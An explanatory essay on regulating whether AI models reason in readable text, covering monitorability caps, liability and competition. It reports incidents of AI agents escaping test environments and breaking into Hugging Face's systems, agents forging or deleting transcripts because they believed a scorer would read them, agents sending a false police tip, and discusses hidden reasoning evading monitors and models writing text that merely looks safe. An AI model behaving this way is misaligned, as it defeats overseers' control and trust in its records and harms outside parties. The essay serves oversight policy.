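Rules would reward written reasoning by easing the review process. The EU code already has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has passed a full assessment. Such a model needs no outside evaluation and no public summary. To qualify, it must score no higher than the reference model on capability tests, apart from minor differences, and nothing about it may suggest a material increase in risk. Reasoning in text doesn't earn a model this status, though a model could presumably lose it if its reasoning became harder to read. A regulator could extend the idea by shortening the review for models whose reasoning a monitor can read well.

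The incentive would be strong, because skipping a four-week evaluation might let a company release a leading model that much sooner. But it could easily reward the wrong thing. If the reward depended on the length or clarity of the text, companies would train for those qualities, which reveal little about where the reasoning happens. Even the reward for informative text in *Monitorability Is Trainable* made outputs easier to predict without clearly making the answers depend more on the reasoning. A safer version would use secret tests with planted misbehaviour and exclude any model trained directly on its chain of thought.

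### Two caps and four models

These rules would treat the same models differently. In an invented example, four models all start from the 60-layer transformer with a depth of 5,160. A regulator is considering whether to cap depth at 10,000 or to cap the no-CoT time horizon at 10 minutes unless the company adds safeguards.

| Model | Depth | No-CoT horizon | Under the depth cap | Under the horizon cap |
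|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the original | 5,160 | 3 minutes | Allowed | Allowed |
| B: feeds back its hidden state at each of 1,000 tokens | about 5.2 million | 20 minutes | Stopped | Needs safeguards |
| C: same design as A, much better pretraining | 5,160 | 20 minutes | Allowed | Needs safeguards |
| D: runs its layers four times per token | about 20,600 | 4 minutes | Stopped | Allowed |

The depth cap rules out B, whose silent chains have no fixed limit, but allows C, which can do as much silent reasoning as B on the tasks in the test. It also rules out D, which is barely harder to monitor than A. The horizon cap rules out both B and C and allows D.

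Better pretraining made C better at nearly everything, with or without written reasoning, so the company can't easily remove the silent ability and keep the rest. A rule that banned models above 10 minutes would therefore, in effect, limit general capability. One participant in the discussion of Hubinger's proposal made a similar objection, calling the proposal somewhat of a capability cap, but still favoured it. The objection is much weaker if crossing the limit triggers safeguards instead of a ban, because the company can then go ahead with C once it has another reliable way to monitor it.

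Redwood Research's comparison of silent ability with overall ability distinguishes B from C. If C's silent ability rose in step with its other abilities, C would lie on the past trend, while B would lie well above it. This helps to determine whether the architecture explains the silent ability, but C is no safer to deploy than B, because a monitor misses the same 20 minutes of silent work in both models.

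Suppose B's first version hasn't learned to use its hidden channel and has a horizon of only 4 minutes. It would pass the horizon cap, and so might the full-bandwidth models described earlier, which seemed to use little of their available depth. Only a rule about architecture would stop B at that stage. A regulator that wants to prevent both problems therefore needs both kinds of rule, and the architectural one should preferably cover only unlimited silent chains so that it doesn't restrict D.

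### Investigations, accountability and competition

In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they relied on a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Greenblatt, who took part, later said that silent reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation.

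The transcripts were an imperfect record. The agents had looked for ways to forge or delete them because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better ones. The risk of forgery makes written reasoning more valuable in one respect, because an agent that plans a forgery in writing leaves evidence of the plan. Greenblatt argued that agents capable of long silent reasoning could have constructed an elaborate false story without revealing it.

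OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. A rule requiring models to write out their reasoning would not have prevented the incident unless it also required someone to read that reasoning. The main model was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend for production, so a rule that applies only once a model is on the market might not have covered it.

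*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) bases an argument about accountability on a series of incidents like this in 2026. They include agents from Anthropic running commands on outside servers and sending a false tip to a police department, and a Google model hacking several companies after escaping a test. It argues that developers must not give up scrutability, meaning the ability of others to examine what an AI system did and why, to gain capability.

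Written reasoning might help a court decide who is responsible for an agent's actions. Suppose an agent working for an accounting firm copies a client's files to an outside server. The firm may have told it to, someone may have planted an instruction in an email, or the agent may have ignored a rule it understood. The log of commands would be the same in each case, but different people would be responsible. If the agent wrote down no reasoning, investigators may have only that log. A line such as "the email from the client says to upload everything here" would give them something to check. The stated reason could still be false, as the experiments on unmentioned hints showed, so a court should treat it as a lead and look for other evidence.

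Competition is another reason for a rule, since a company that alone gave up the savings from hidden reasoning would lose customers to its competitors. The Taiwanese commentary *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀* (張恭銘, 2026) reports that HybridAgent, a design that moves an agent's thinking into hidden states, cuts the cost of that thinking by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. If thinking made up 60% of an agent's running costs, a threefold cut would reduce the total by 40%.

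Suppose two companies each gain 3 units of profit by switching to silent reasoning, but every switch costs both companies 2 units because serious incidents become more likely and harder to explain. A company that switches gains 1 unit whatever the other does, but if both switch, each gains 3 and loses 4, leaving both 1 unit worse off than if neither had. A binding rule would let both keep their models reasoning in writing. The numbers could be different, since a company also benefits from being able to read its own models' reasoning. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck on progress, which would give developers a selfish reason to preserve it. He also wants widely mandated safety bars, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

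### Objections to a requirement

The most obvious objection to requiring written reasoning is that it is slow, and a requirement could deny people cheaper and faster models that would have harmed nobody. How much this matters depends on the rule. A ban on unlimited silent chains would not affect developers of ordinary transformers today, since their designs already comply, but it would deny them future savings like those reported for HybridAgent. Regulators could also limit the ban to the most capable models and exempt, for example, a small translation model. A rule that forced models to write more than they need would be far more expensive, and there is little reason to want one.

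A more serious problem is that a company can comply with a rule about written reasoning while its model does the important reasoning silently. Liability makes this worse, because if a model's written reasoning can become evidence against its developer, the developer has an incentive to train the model to write nothing incriminating. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation about showing chains of thought to users for a related reason, which is that legal and reputational worries could push companies to make the text look safe. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from such pressure.

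Regulators can judge written reasoning by what a monitor catches and by causal tests, and keep those tests out of training. They can also give investigators access to the reasoning without publishing it. In liability cases, a court or legislature could count missing or uninformative reasoning against the developer, so that leaving reasoning unwritten wouldn't be the safe choice. These measures reduce but don't remove the incentive to write for show, which is a good reason to prefer rules about architecture and disclosure to rewards for the text itself.

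Critics can also say that the measurements are too immature for legal thresholds, and they are right about most exact thresholds. The intervals around leading models' no-CoT horizons in *Think Fast* were so wide that a 10-minute limit would fall well inside them. OpenAI describes a similar weakness in its monitorability score. The intervention tests count only questions on which a hint seems to change the model's behaviour, but the apparent change can be due to chance. If a hint has no effect and a model shows the behaviour half the time with or without it, ten runs with the hint and ten without will still show an increase about 41% of the time, and the question will wrongly be included in the score.

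Disclosure is the natural response, because it needs no threshold and produces data that a regulator could later use to set one. A regulator can also act on large differences before it can measure small ones, because no plausible error would make a silent chain of 5 million steps look like one of 5,000. If a numerical limit is unavoidable, it should include a margin for error, which the EU code already asks companies to add when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

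The growth of silent ability with general capability is a harder problem. If OpenAI is right that better pretraining caused much of the drop in Astra's monitorability, a rule about architecture will not preserve written reasoning for long, and nobody wants to forbid good pretraining. Such a rule can still keep the decline gradual. If silent ability grows with each generation, evaluators have a chance to notice that it is approaching a limit, whereas a switch to unlimited hidden states could remove most of the written reasoning at once. Developers can also keep some monitorability by running a smaller model for longer, although this takes more computation.

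This adds weight to the final objection, that regulators should require better ways of watching models instead of protecting one that is fading. 張恭銘 quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as arguing that transparent chains of thought are important but not enough, and that the most trustworthy system is one that stays safe even when nobody can fully trust the model inside it. That is sound advice for limiting what an agent can do, but it is less helpful for finding out what the agent intended. Guan and colleagues found that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and a log of actions may not show that a model deliberately did badly on a test.

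Activations could eventually fill the gap, and Henry argues that investigators should have been able to use them in July. The words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. But Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models doing long tasks in complex settings, and those are the cases that matter most. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that read both the text and the activations.

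A rule can allow for that progress by specifying a result instead of a method. A company that wanted to use unlimited silent reasoning would have to show outside evaluators that its monitor, whatever data it uses, catches planted sabotage at least as often as a monitor of written reasoning does on a comparable model. Few if any companies could show this today, so the rule would in practice require written reasoning until another method worked as well.
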